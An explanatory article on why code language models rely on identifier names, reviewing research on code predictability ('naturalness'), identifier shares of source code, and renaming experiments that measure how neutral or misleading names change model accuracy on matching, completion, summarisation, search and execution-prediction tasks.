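# Why code language models lean on identifier names: predictable code, memorised data and learned semantics

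## Identifier names and how a code model reads them

A code language model is a statistical model that has learned, from large collections of source code, to predict how a piece of code continues. People use such models to write, complete, explain and check software. The answers often change when someone alters nothing but the names in a program, although the program still does the same thing. A small Python function shows what this involves. It returns the largest number in a list:

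```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Here is the same function with neutral names, placeholders that reveal nothing about its purpose:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = var0[0]
    for var2 in var0:
        if var2 > var1:
            var1 = var2
    return var1
```

And here it is with misleading names, which suggest something the code does not do:

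```python
def total_cost(prices):
    total = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        if price > total:
            total = price
    return total
```

Given the list [3, 8, 5], all three return 8. Someone who relied only on the names would expect the last one to add up the prices and return 16.

Python treats the three alike because it refers to local variables by slot number. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, translates a function into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, before running it. According to the Python documentation's *dis* page, the instructions that fetch and store a local variable identify it by its position in a table. In the first version, `numbers` has slot 0, `best` has slot 1 and `n` has slot 2. The line `best = numbers[0]` becomes instructions to fetch slot 0, fetch the constant 0, take the element at that position and store it in slot 1. The line `total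 = prices[0]` becomes the same instructions. The names stay in the table, and Python's disassembler prints them beside the slot numbers for human readers.

An identifier is a name the programmer chooses for a variable, parameter, function, class or module. In the first version, the identifiers are `largest`, `numbers`, `best` and `n`, while `def`, `for`, `if` and `return` are Python keywords. A binding is the link between a name and the thing it stands for. The Python documentation's *Execution model* lists the constructs that create bindings, including function and class definitions, parameters, assignments, `for` loops and imports. A scope is the part of the program in which a name is visible. Every occurrence of a name refers to some binding, which Python looks for starting from the nearest enclosing scope. Two functions can each have a variable called `n`, and the two bindings are unrelated.

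Consistent renaming, also called alpha-renaming, replaces a name and all references to it, so that the program behaves as before. Renaming only some of the references breaks the program. If someone changes `best` to `top` in the second line of `largest` and nowhere else, the comparison `n > best` uses a variable that has no value yet, and Python stops with an error. The new name must also not be in use already. Renaming `n` to `best` would merge two variables into one, and the function would return the last number in the list, 5, without an error.

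Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming framework called Face/Off to test code models, guard against such slips by comparing syntax trees, the branching structures a parser produces from a program. The trees before and after renaming must match in everything except the identifiers. Some names affect behaviour, such as an attribute that other code looks up by its spelling, and a fair test has to leave those unchanged.

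### Tokens and next-token training

A language model receives a program only as text. A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts that text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Keywords and punctuation are usually single tokens, while a long identifier often becomes several. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) gives `getFinalResults` as an example of an identifier that programmers build from smaller words. A tokenizer might cut it into `get`, `Final` and `Results`, though the exact cuts differ between models. A name that was absent from the training data can therefore still consist of familiar parts.

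In training, the model takes a stretch of code and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next, using only the tokens before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, and repeats this over an enormous number of positions. Chat assistants start with this training and then go through more. This initial training treats identifiers like any other tokens. A wrong guess at `best` counts in the same way as a wrong guess at `return`, and the model can use any earlier token as a clue, including identifiers.

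The simplest models of this kind only count. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, describe how such a model estimates the chance that a token follows three others. It counts how often the four occur in a row in a collection of programs, and divides by how often the first three do. Counting models handle renaming badly. Allamanis and colleagues compare the loop headers `for(int i=N; i>=0; i--)` and `for(int j=M; j>=0; j--)`, which differ only in their names. A model that counts long exact sequences treats them as unrelated, so examples of one don't help it predict the other. A neural network can learn to represent both with similar lists of numbers, so that what it learns from one carries over to the other. Next-token training therefore does not by itself make a model treat renamed code as unrelated.

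Researchers measure how well a model predicts a text by its cross-entropy, the average number of bits per token:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token i | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 as 2 bits, one with probability 1/16 as 4 bits, and a certain token as 0. Hindle and colleagues describe the result as measuring how "surprised" a model is by a document. A lower value means the text is more predictable.

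This table compares two versions of the fourth line of the example function: `if n > best:` and, with the misleading names, `if price > total:`. Each has five tokens. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Token (original / misleading) | p, original names | Bits | p, misleading names | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` / `if` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| `n` / `price` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
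| `>` / `>` | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| `best` / `total` | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| `:` / `:` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | 5 | | 10 |

With the original names, H is 5/5 = 1 bit per token, the uncertainty of a coin toss. With the misleading names, it is 10/5 = 2 bits per token, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options. Two of the five extra bits come from `if`, a keyword that the renaming did not change. After `total = prices[0]` and a loop over prices, most programmers would write a line that adds to the total, so an `if` is less likely there. Names can therefore affect a model's predictions about the rest of the code.

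Higher cross-entropy means only that the code is less predictable to the model. A model can give a line a low probability and still correctly describe what it does, so cross-entropy alone doesn't show how much a model's answers depend on names.

### How much of source code consists of identifiers

The often-repeated figure that identifiers make up about 70 per cent of source code refers to characters and goes back to *Concise and Consistent Naming* (Deißenböck and Pizka, 2005). The paper analysed a version of Eclipse, a programming environment written in Java, with about two million lines of code. Identifiers made up 25.6 million of its 35.8 million characters, or 72 per cent, but only 2,873,232 of its 8,769,534 tokens, or 33 per cent. The percentages differ so much because identifiers averaged 8.9 characters, while delimiters such as brackets, commas and semicolons made up 47 per cent of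 the tokens and had one character each. The journal version (2006) repeated the count on a later Eclipse of 2.7 million lines and found that identifiers made up 71.5 per cent of characters and 33.0 per cent of tokens.

The remembered figure is therefore right for characters, but only if comments and blank space are excluded. The count covers keywords, delimiters, operators, identifiers and literals (values written directly into the code, such as `0`), so identifiers make up less than 72 per cent of a whole source file. People often omit this condition when they repeat the figure. Allamanis and colleagues, for example, write of almost 70 per cent "of all characters".

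Identifiers make up a smaller share of the characters when comments are counted. Shape of Code's *Identifier names chosen to hold the same information* (2026) cites a study of C programs in which identifiers account for around 40 per cent of the non-whitespace characters and 29 per cent of the tokens, while comments account for 31 per cent of the characters. If both character percentages have the same base, leaving out the comments would raise the identifiers' share to about 58 per cent. The rest of the gap to the Eclipse figure presumably comes from shorter names in C, since the token shares are close. The shares are roughly similar in the short function `largest`, where identifiers supply 11 of the 27 tokens and 47 of the 74 characters, not counting spaces.

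The token share is the more relevant number for a language model, because training averages over tokens. Identifiers probably make up more than one third of the tokens a model learns to predict, because these counts treat each identifier as one token, while a model's tokenizer often splits a long one into several.

### Name reliance

Name reliance is how much a model's output changes when only identifiers change. Researchers measure it by giving the model the same program with different names and comparing the results. Shen and colleagues use the original names, replacements close in meaning to them, neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and misleading names. They take the misleading names from an unrelated piece of code and assign them by type and order of appearance.

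Replacing the original names with neutral ones removes a clue, so a model may do worse because it has less information. Misleading names also add a false clue, which may shift the output towards whatever they suggest. In one of their tests, Shen and colleagues showed a model some code with two descriptions, the correct one and the one for the code that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the correct description in 98.98 per cent of cases with the original names, the same percentage with neutral names, and 76.11 per cent with misleading names.

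How much a model relies on names depends on the task as well as the model. Shen and colleagues also asked three models from 2024 (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B) to state the type of a variable, such as number or text, in 317 cases where the surrounding code already determined the answer. Renaming only that variable changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

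All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) describes an attempt to use a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (released by Anthropic in early 2026), to turn deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. Wrong but plausible names survived in the reconstructed code.

Names usually fit the code, so they are good evidence of what it does, and relying on them is not an error in itself. Deißenböck and Pizka discuss a short, elegant function that is very hard to understand because its author named it `p`. If it is renamed `permutation`, the reader only has to check that the body produces permutations, which is much easier than working out the purpose from nothing. When a snippet calls a function defined in another file, a model has only the name and the surrounding code to go on. Relying on the name becomes an error when the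 model can see all the code and the code contradicts the name, as in `total_cost`, but the model's answer still follows the name.

Code models may rely on identifier names for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same model. Human-written code is repetitive enough for statistical models to predict, a finding known as naturalness, and unfamiliar names may disrupt the patterns those predictions depend on. Names are also good evidence of what code does, so training on ordinary code may teach a model to weight them heavily, even in the rare cases where they are misleading. A familiar name may also trigger recall of memorised training data, so that the model repeats an answer from training instead of working from the code it was given.

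Models may instead have learned semantics, meaning internal knowledge of what code does that carries over to code with unfamiliar names. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Giving variables neutral names only slightly weakened the signal inside language models that marks a variable's role in a program. The signal's score fell by 0.006 to 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the test didn't change the other identifiers or the comments, so part of the signal may have come from them.

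## How much model performance changes when names are removed or made misleading

How much a model's performance drops depends on the task and on whether the new names are meaningless or misleading. The broadest comparison comes from the Face/Off experiments of September 2026, in which Shen and colleagues tested original, similar, neutral and misleading names on four tasks. They took the similar names from CodeBERT, a small code model from 2020, and the misleading ones from a randomly chosen program, called the donor.

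Three of the four tasks used 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of open-source code with descriptions. In matching, the model received a function and a short description and answered whether they matched. In search, it ranked functions by how well they fit a description. In summarisation, it described a function in one sentence. The fourth task, completion, used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The model received the first lines of a function, without the English problem description, and wrote the rest. Tests checked whether the result worked.

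The chat models were 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Smaller models from 2020 to 2024 were tested on search and summarisation.

### Matching code to descriptions

This table gives the percentage of correct answers in the matching task. Half of the descriptions were correct, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
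|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |

Every model did worse with neutral names than with the original ones, and worse again with misleading names. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-3.5-turbo's neutral score as 71.5, which is its score for similar names in the main results, so one of the two is presumably a slip.)

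The models mostly erred by rejecting correct descriptions. With the original names, all four models rejected every wrong description. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5 per cent of the correct descriptions with the original names, 59.5 per cent with neutral names and 39.2 per cent with misleading names. It still rejected every wrong description when the names were neutral. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, accepting 18 per cent of the wrong descriptions when the names were misleading.

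A model that rejects more correct descriptions may have become worse at recognising what the code does, or only less likely to answer yes. The donor test, in which a model chooses between the true description and the donor's, helps to distinguish these explanations. GPT-4o-mini did equally well with original and neutral names, Llama 3 70B stayed at 98.6 per cent, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell only from 99.0 to 98.6. The neutral code therefore still contained enough information for these three models to pick the right description. Their losses in the yes-or-no task seem to come largely from a greater tendency to answer no, although choosing between two unrelated descriptions is also easier.

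Misleading names had a much larger effect on the choice. The three stronger models fell to between 73.3 and 78.7 per cent, picking the donor's description in roughly a quarter of cases, compared with about one in a hundred before. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 92.8 per cent with the original names to 81.4 with neutral names and 52.4 with misleading ones. A model that always followed the names would have scored close to zero. GPT-3.5-turbo was probably not guessing when the names were misleading, even though its score was close to chance, because it did far better than chance when the names carried no information. The wrong names must have pulled many of its answers towards the donor's description.

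Misleading names also shifted the models' summaries toward the donor function's description. The summaries resembled that description more than a random one, but they still resembled the true description most.

### Completing a function

Completion gave a less regular pattern. The table shows the percentage of completed functions that passed the tests.

| Model | Original | Similar | Neutral | Misleading |
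|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with neutral names than with the original ones. All four models did better with neutral names than with similar ones, which is odd if performance depends on how much useful information a name contains. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can introduce its own associations, while a placeholder like `var0` does not, but they did not test this. They also point out that identifiers make up only a small part of the input here, and that the operations and data flow remain visible. All four models did worst with misleading names.

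One of their examples shows how a wrong name can redirect a completion. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation, which is how far numbers lie from their mean on average. It begins like this:

```python
def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers: list[float]) -> float:
    mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

GPT-3.5-turbo correctly added a line that averages the distances from `mean`. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4], the mean is 2.5, the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the result is 1.0. With the donor's names, the same two lines look like this:

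```python
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still computes an average, which makes no sense as a count of even numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo nevertheless counted the even numbers in the list and stored the result in `even_count`. This overwrites the average, so the only calculation in the supplied code has no effect. The model then subtracted that count from the length of the list to get the number of odd numbers, and returned the difference between the two counts, which is 0 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

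Shen and colleagues also swapped two of the original names, so that the function was called `mean` and the variable that holds the average was called `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned that variable, which gives 2.5.

With neutral names, the model completed the function correctly and stored the result in a variable called `mad`, the usual abbreviation. The average alone doesn't explain this, because a function that starts by computing a mean could just as well go on to compute the variance. But the paper's illustration of the input includes an example call with the result 1.0, which would rule out the variance. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have seen the problem in training, since HumanEval has been public for years. The example comes from cases that the model got right with the original names and wrong after renaming, so it shows how such errors happen but not how common they are.

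### Summarising classes and contest solutions

In the Face/Off summarisation task, GPT-4o-mini's ROUGE-L score fell from 17.8 with original names to 14.4 with neutral names and 13.7 with misleading ones. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares with a reference description in the same order, on a scale up to 100. All eight models in this task scored lowest with misleading names.

ROUGE-L, however, is a poor guide to whether a model understood the code. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in each function, which destroys the program, GPT-3.5-turbo still scored 15.0, the same as on intact code with neutral names. A list of familiar words is apparently enough to produce a summary with some of the right vocabulary.

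In the same task, the function's own name mattered most. When Shen and colleagues replaced a single identifier in each function, replacing the function's name led to the lowest average score, 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. Function names appeared only 1.1 times per function on average, while parameters appeared 3.3 times, so the number of changed words cannot explain the difference. A function's name usually sums up what the whole function does, which is also what a one-sentence summary should contain.

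Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used a measure that depends less on exact wording. GPT-4o rated how well each summary matched a reference in meaning, and they converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. They tested GPT-4o (2024) and three models from 2025: Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The code came from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes written for practical purposes, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with solutions. This table shows the scores before and after renaming.

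| Code summarised | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 |
| Methods in those classes | 65.9 → 44.6 | 56.0 → 48.1 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 |
| Contest solutions | 73.4 → 70.1 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |

The four models were almost equal at summarising classes with the original names, but after renaming, the best scored 18 points higher than the worst. A benchmark of code with good names can therefore hide large differences in how well models perform without them.

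One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. With names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and described how it is set up and won. Without them, it described updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, line by line, and never mentioned a game. That description may well have been accurate, but it lost marks because the reference summary states what the class is for. The code itself contains only arithmetic on a grid, so a programmer who had never played Minesweeper could not have worked out its purpose either.

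Performance fell far less on contest solutions, and Le and colleagues offer two reasons. Variable names in these solutions are already short, with a median length of about 2 characters against about 8 in ClassEval, so renaming removes less information. The solutions also implement standard algorithms, which a model can recognise from their structure. One solution turns a string into a palindrome by replacing each pair of mirrored characters with the smaller of the two. Its function name, `makeSmallestPalindrome`, reveals its purpose, but the models described the function the same way without that name. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

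### Searching for code

Code search engines usually rely on embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine ranks pieces of code by how similar their lists are to the query's. A common measure of ranking quality is the mean reciprocal rank. Each query scores 1 if the right code comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all queries, multiplied here by 100.

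In the Face/Off experiments, the score of OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 (2024) fell from 91.5 to 72.2 with neutral names and to 47.2 with misleading ones. CodeBERT's score fell further, from 93.1 to 72.8 and 37.1. GraphCodeBERT, a variant of CodeBERT that also receives information on how data flows between variables, scored 79.8 with neutral names. The data-flow information seems to have partly made up for the missing names, but GraphCodeBERT's score still fell to 45.8 with misleading ones.

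In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of code become hard to find when identifiers are replaced with neutral names. They collected 1,245 C and C++ functions from 45 open-source projects and had language models describe each one without using its identifiers. They then grouped the functions by how much they depend on code defined elsewhere in the project. The strongest embedding model they tested, Voyage-code-3 (late 2024), dropped slightly with neutral names, from 86.9 to 84.2, on functions that use only standard types and library functions. Its score fell from 92.1 to 77.2 on functions that use types defined by the project, and from 80.5 to 31.4 on functions that call the project's own helper functions.

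The name `compress_block` gives a reader a good idea of what the helper does, but a reader who sees a call to `func_b` has to look up the definition. When Wang and colleagues put the helpers' code in the same snippet as the function that calls them, Voyage-code-3 scored 58.6 with neutral names. The two scores for code with helpers aren't strictly comparable, because in one setting each helper also counted as a correct result. Still, the definitions seem to have replaced some of the information in the names. They did not replace all of it, since the model scored 85.4 on the same long snippets with the original names.

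Other models lost more. OpenAI's large embedding model (early 2024) fell from 81.7 to 37.1 on functions with project-defined types. Random names usually hurt performance more than neutral ones, probably because neutral placeholders like `func_a` and `var_b` still show which names are functions and which are variables.

Shen and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in the matching task. They hid the names of outside functions and variables by adding a line that gives each one a neutral alias. This lowered accuracy by a further 2.3 to 3.8 points compared with neutral code that had similar but useless lines added. The original name still appeared once, in the added line, so the test probably understates how much these names contribute.

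### Newer models

No published test appears to compare how a model from the second half of 2026 performs on code with and without the original names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) measures how well Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek models restore lost names, but not how much losing those names affects their performance on other tasks.

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 (2025) on 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for specifying how concurrent and distributed systems behave. The models read an English description of a system and wrote a formal specification, which a program then checked. Replacing the names in the task with random strings lowered Opus 4.8's score from 28 to 18 per cent correct and GPT-5's from 9 to 7 per cent. Opus 4.8 is the most recent frontier model with a result of this kind. It came out in May 2026, according to the release dates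 in *3DCodeEdit* (2026), and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

Most of that loss came from the grading. The checker looks up certain parts of a specification by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks it required at least one name that wasn't in the description. A model can guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK` but not `Octvcq`. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the same answers by whether they allowed the right behaviour, regardless of names, the loss shrank to about 3 points for Opus 4.8 and to nothing for GPT-5. The models were writing specifications rather than interpreting existing ones, so the result is weak evidence of how they would read misleading code. But it shows that a renaming test can produce a large drop that has little to do with the model.

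Other recent tests found clearer losses. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that renaming across whole projects lowered the bug-fixing scores of GPT-5.1 (2025), GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (both 2026) by 6.0 to 7.4 points. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 (2025) fell from 99 to 76 per cent at predicting the output of short programs. Both tests used well-known public benchmarks, so part of these losses may come from memorised answers.

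### Tasks that the code itself settles

In execution prediction, a model states what a program outputs for a given input. This is the clearest case of a question whose answer follows entirely from the code in view, because consistent renaming cannot change the output. Le and colleagues tested it on 37 ClassEval tasks and 96 contest solutions, chosen for their complexity, and ran each one five times. Besides neutral and misleading names, they tried look-alike strings made of characters such as `l` and `1`, and terms from an unrelated field such as medicine. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

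| Model and code | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, classes | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, classes | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, classes | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, classes | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, contest | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
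| Qwen3-Coder 480B, contest | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, contest | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, contest | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

The models scored lower on nearly all the renamed versions than on the original, but the losses don't follow the pattern of the other tasks. On contest code, misleading names lowered GPT-4o's score by less than 1 point, while neutral names lowered it by 7. Look-alike strings lowered all four models' scores the most there. Strings like `l11l1l` and `l1l1ll` are hard to tell apart but don't suggest any wrong behaviour, so these losses may come from mixing up variables while tracing the program. The samples are also small. One task out of 37 is worth 2.7 points, so many of the differences for classes amount to two or three tasks.

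*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested how well seven small models from 2023 to 2025 predicted the outputs of 20 short functions, and compared their results with those of 50 computer science students who had done the same tasks. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), predicted 63.8 per cent of outputs correctly with original names, 64.2 per cent with neutral names and 51.8 per cent with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B (July 2025) scored 45.0, 44.0 and 34.2 per cent. Both models reason step by step before answering, and both did about as well with neutral names as with the original ones, but misleading names lowered their scores by about 12 and 11 percentage points. The students scored 40.5, 38.7 and 38.0 per cent, so misleading names affected them much less on average. Most of the other models scored so low on the original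 code that changes in their scores mean little.

Translating a program into another language also depends only on what the code does. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) scrambled short functions with five methods, two of which replace identifiers with meaningless ones, and had models translate the results into Python. Averaged over all five methods, GPT-4.1 (2025) fell only from 92.9 to 90.0 per cent correct, and Qwen3-Coder-30B (2025) rose from 88.3 to 90.5. An older and weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (2024), fell from 71.8 to 59.6. The averages don't isolate the effect of renaming, but they suggest that a large effect on the stronger models is unlikely.

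The smallest effects were in Shen and colleagues' type-inference test, where renaming a variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points. They took variables from 217 projects and removed comments and annotations that would reveal the type, so that a model had to work it out from the code. For example, a variable that starts at `0` and grows by 1 in a loop holds a whole number, whatever its name. The misleading names were real identifiers that usually go with a different type. They did not lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 82.6 per cent with the original name, 79.5 with a neutral name and 84.9 with a misleading one.

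This control changed only one name, so it is an imperfect comparison with the other Face/Off tasks. A small net change can also hide larger gains and losses. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports an example in SystemVerilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Neutral names raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (2024) by 9.8 points, yet 19.5 per cent of its previously correct answers became wrong.

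Even so, the results vary by task in a fairly consistent way. Names matter most when the question is about the code's purpose, as in summarising a class, or when the relevant code isn't visible, as in searching for functions that call unseen helpers. They matter least when a few visible lines determine the answer, as in type inference. Execution prediction fits this pattern less well, because the code also determines the answer there, but most models still lost accuracy. The task requires a model to track many values over many steps, which leaves more room for names to interfere than reading a type from a single assignment.

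## Why human-written code is predictable, and what names contribute

Training can teach a model to rely on names only if names help it predict code. How much they help depends on how predictable code is and what makes it predictable. Research on both questions goes back to a 2012 paper by Hindle and colleagues, which introduced the term "naturalness" for this predictability. They conjectured that although programming languages allow endless ways to write a program, the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical model should be able to predict them, as it can predict much of what people write in English.

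### Measuring how predictable code is

Hindle and colleagues used n-gram models, which are simple counting models. A trigram model predicts each token from the two before it. Pure counting gives zero probability to any sequence that never occurred in training, and one such sequence in the test code makes the cross-entropy infinite. The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences.

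The Java collection had 15 million tokens from ten open-source projects, including the search library Lucene and a version of Eclipse. The English collection had 3.8 million tokens from the Brown corpus and Project Gutenberg. Hindle and colleagues removed the comments from the code, trained a model on 90 per cent of a project's lines and measured its cross-entropy on the other 10 per cent. They averaged the results of ten such splits.

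English started at about 10 bits per token when the model ignored the context, and fell to just under 8 with longer contexts. Java was far lower throughout. Hindle and colleagues report that it fell steeply until the model used two or three earlier tokens, then levelled off at between 3 and 4 bits. This is equivalent to choosing among 8 to 16 equally likely tokens, compared with nearly 256 for English.

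Hindle and colleagues tested whether Java is more predictable than English only because its grammar is much simpler. They trained a trigram model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. The cross-entropy was always higher than within the same project. Grammar cannot explain this difference, because all ten projects share it. Each project has its own vocabulary and its own habits of calling methods and accessing fields, and a model trained on one project does not learn those of the others.

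A code-completion experiment supported the same conclusion. About half of the trigram model's correct suggestions were not Java keywords, and these non-keyword suggestions included names such as `println`, `iterator` and `toString`.

### Syntax or names

These tests show that projects have regularities beyond grammar, but not how much of the gap between Java and English comes from grammar, because the projects compared were all in Java. Two groups later tried to measure this by deleting the fixed parts of each language, and reached very different conclusions.

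*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2019) compares English with five programming languages. The researchers distinguished closed vocabulary, such as keywords, operators and punctuation, from open vocabulary, to which people keep adding new words. The open vocabulary of code is mainly identifiers, along with literals, while that of English is nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. After they deleted the closed vocabulary, a piece of Java might read `InputStream in FileInputStream file`.

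The table shows how far the median for code was below the median for English, in bits per token, before and after the deletion. An LSTM is a small neural network that can use a longer context than a trigram model.

| Language | Open-vocabulary share of tokens | Trigram, all tokens | Trigram, open vocabulary | LSTM, all tokens | LSTM, open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 38.5% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
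| C | 41.2% | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Clojure | 50.1% | 2.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Ruby | 52.3% | 2.3 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Haskell | 56.5% | 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 7.5 |

The gap grew in every language. Names are harder to predict than punctuation, but the content words of English are harder still. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the figures are clear.)

Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, concluded instead that code without its syntax tokens is only slightly more repetitive than English. Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018), contains an earlier version of the study, with detailed figures, that covers 134 projects in seven programming languages. In Java, syntax made up 59 per cent of the tokens, with separators such as brackets and semicolons at 44 per cent, keywords at 9 per cent and operators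 at 6 per cent.

When Rahman deleted these tokens, the trigram cross-entropy of the remaining code rose by 90 per cent in Java, 82 per cent in Python and 13 per cent in Scala. A rise is unsurprising, since deleting the easiest tokens raises the average, so the comparison with English is more informative. Before the deletion, English from Project Gutenberg needed 2.7 times as many bits per token as Java. Afterwards it needed 1.4 times as many, and English from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, needed only 1.2 times as many.

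The choice of English explains part of the disagreement. Gutenberg ranges from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde, while programmers on Stack Overflow discuss a narrow set of topics. Rahman also reduced the words in the Stack Overflow posts to their stems, which makes the text easier to predict by merging forms such as "file" and "files". Casalnuovo and colleagues likewise found that the gap between Java and English depends on the kind of English. In their LSTM results, science fiction was about 4.1 bits per token harder to predict than complete Java code, but two kinds of specialised English, United States law and cooking recipes, were only about 1.1 bits harder.

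The two groups also summarised their results differently, with Rahman using averages and Casalnuovo and colleagues comparing medians. Predicting a name that has just appeared may take almost no bits, while a new one can take more than 20. A few names that are very hard to predict raise the average but hardly affect the median, so medians probably make code look more predictable. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) give another reason in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, where they attribute the findings of a rival study, apparently Rahman's, to a different way of removing the syntax from the two languages.

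A further test by Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu suggests that structure matters a great deal. They added grammatical labels to the text, showing, for example, that a name or a bracket came next, and measured only how well a model predicted the words themselves. For the larger of their two LSTMs, this shrank the gap between Java and English from 3.4 to 0.7 bits, or by about four fifths. The labels made 23 per cent of Java tokens completely certain, but only 5 per cent of English ones. The paper concludes that grammar explains some of the difference. Its share is smaller than four fifths, because the labels also reveal choices that grammar leaves open, such as whether the programmer wrote a loop or a method call.

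Code is more predictable than general English in all these comparisons, but much of the difference comes from punctuation and keywords. Without them, code is still more predictable than English, by anywhere from about 20 per cent to several bits per token, depending on the comparison.

Some names are also much easier to predict than others. Rahman removed the syntax tokens from Java code and found that it needed about 30 per cent more bits per token with the projects' own names included than with only names from Java's standard library. Even the library names were harder to predict than complete Java code, which includes brackets and semicolons. Banking and healthcare programs open and close files in the same way, but only a banking program is likely to contain a class called `BankAccount`.

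### Predicting names as training data grows

If names are harder to predict than the rest of code, a model should keep learning them after it has learned the grammar. Allamanis and Sutton (2013), in *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, tested this on 14,807 Java projects with 352 million lines of code. They trained a trigram model on 1.1 billion tokens and tested it on projects outside the training set. It averaged 4.9 bits per token, compared with the 6 bits they cite from Hindle and colleagues' smaller models.

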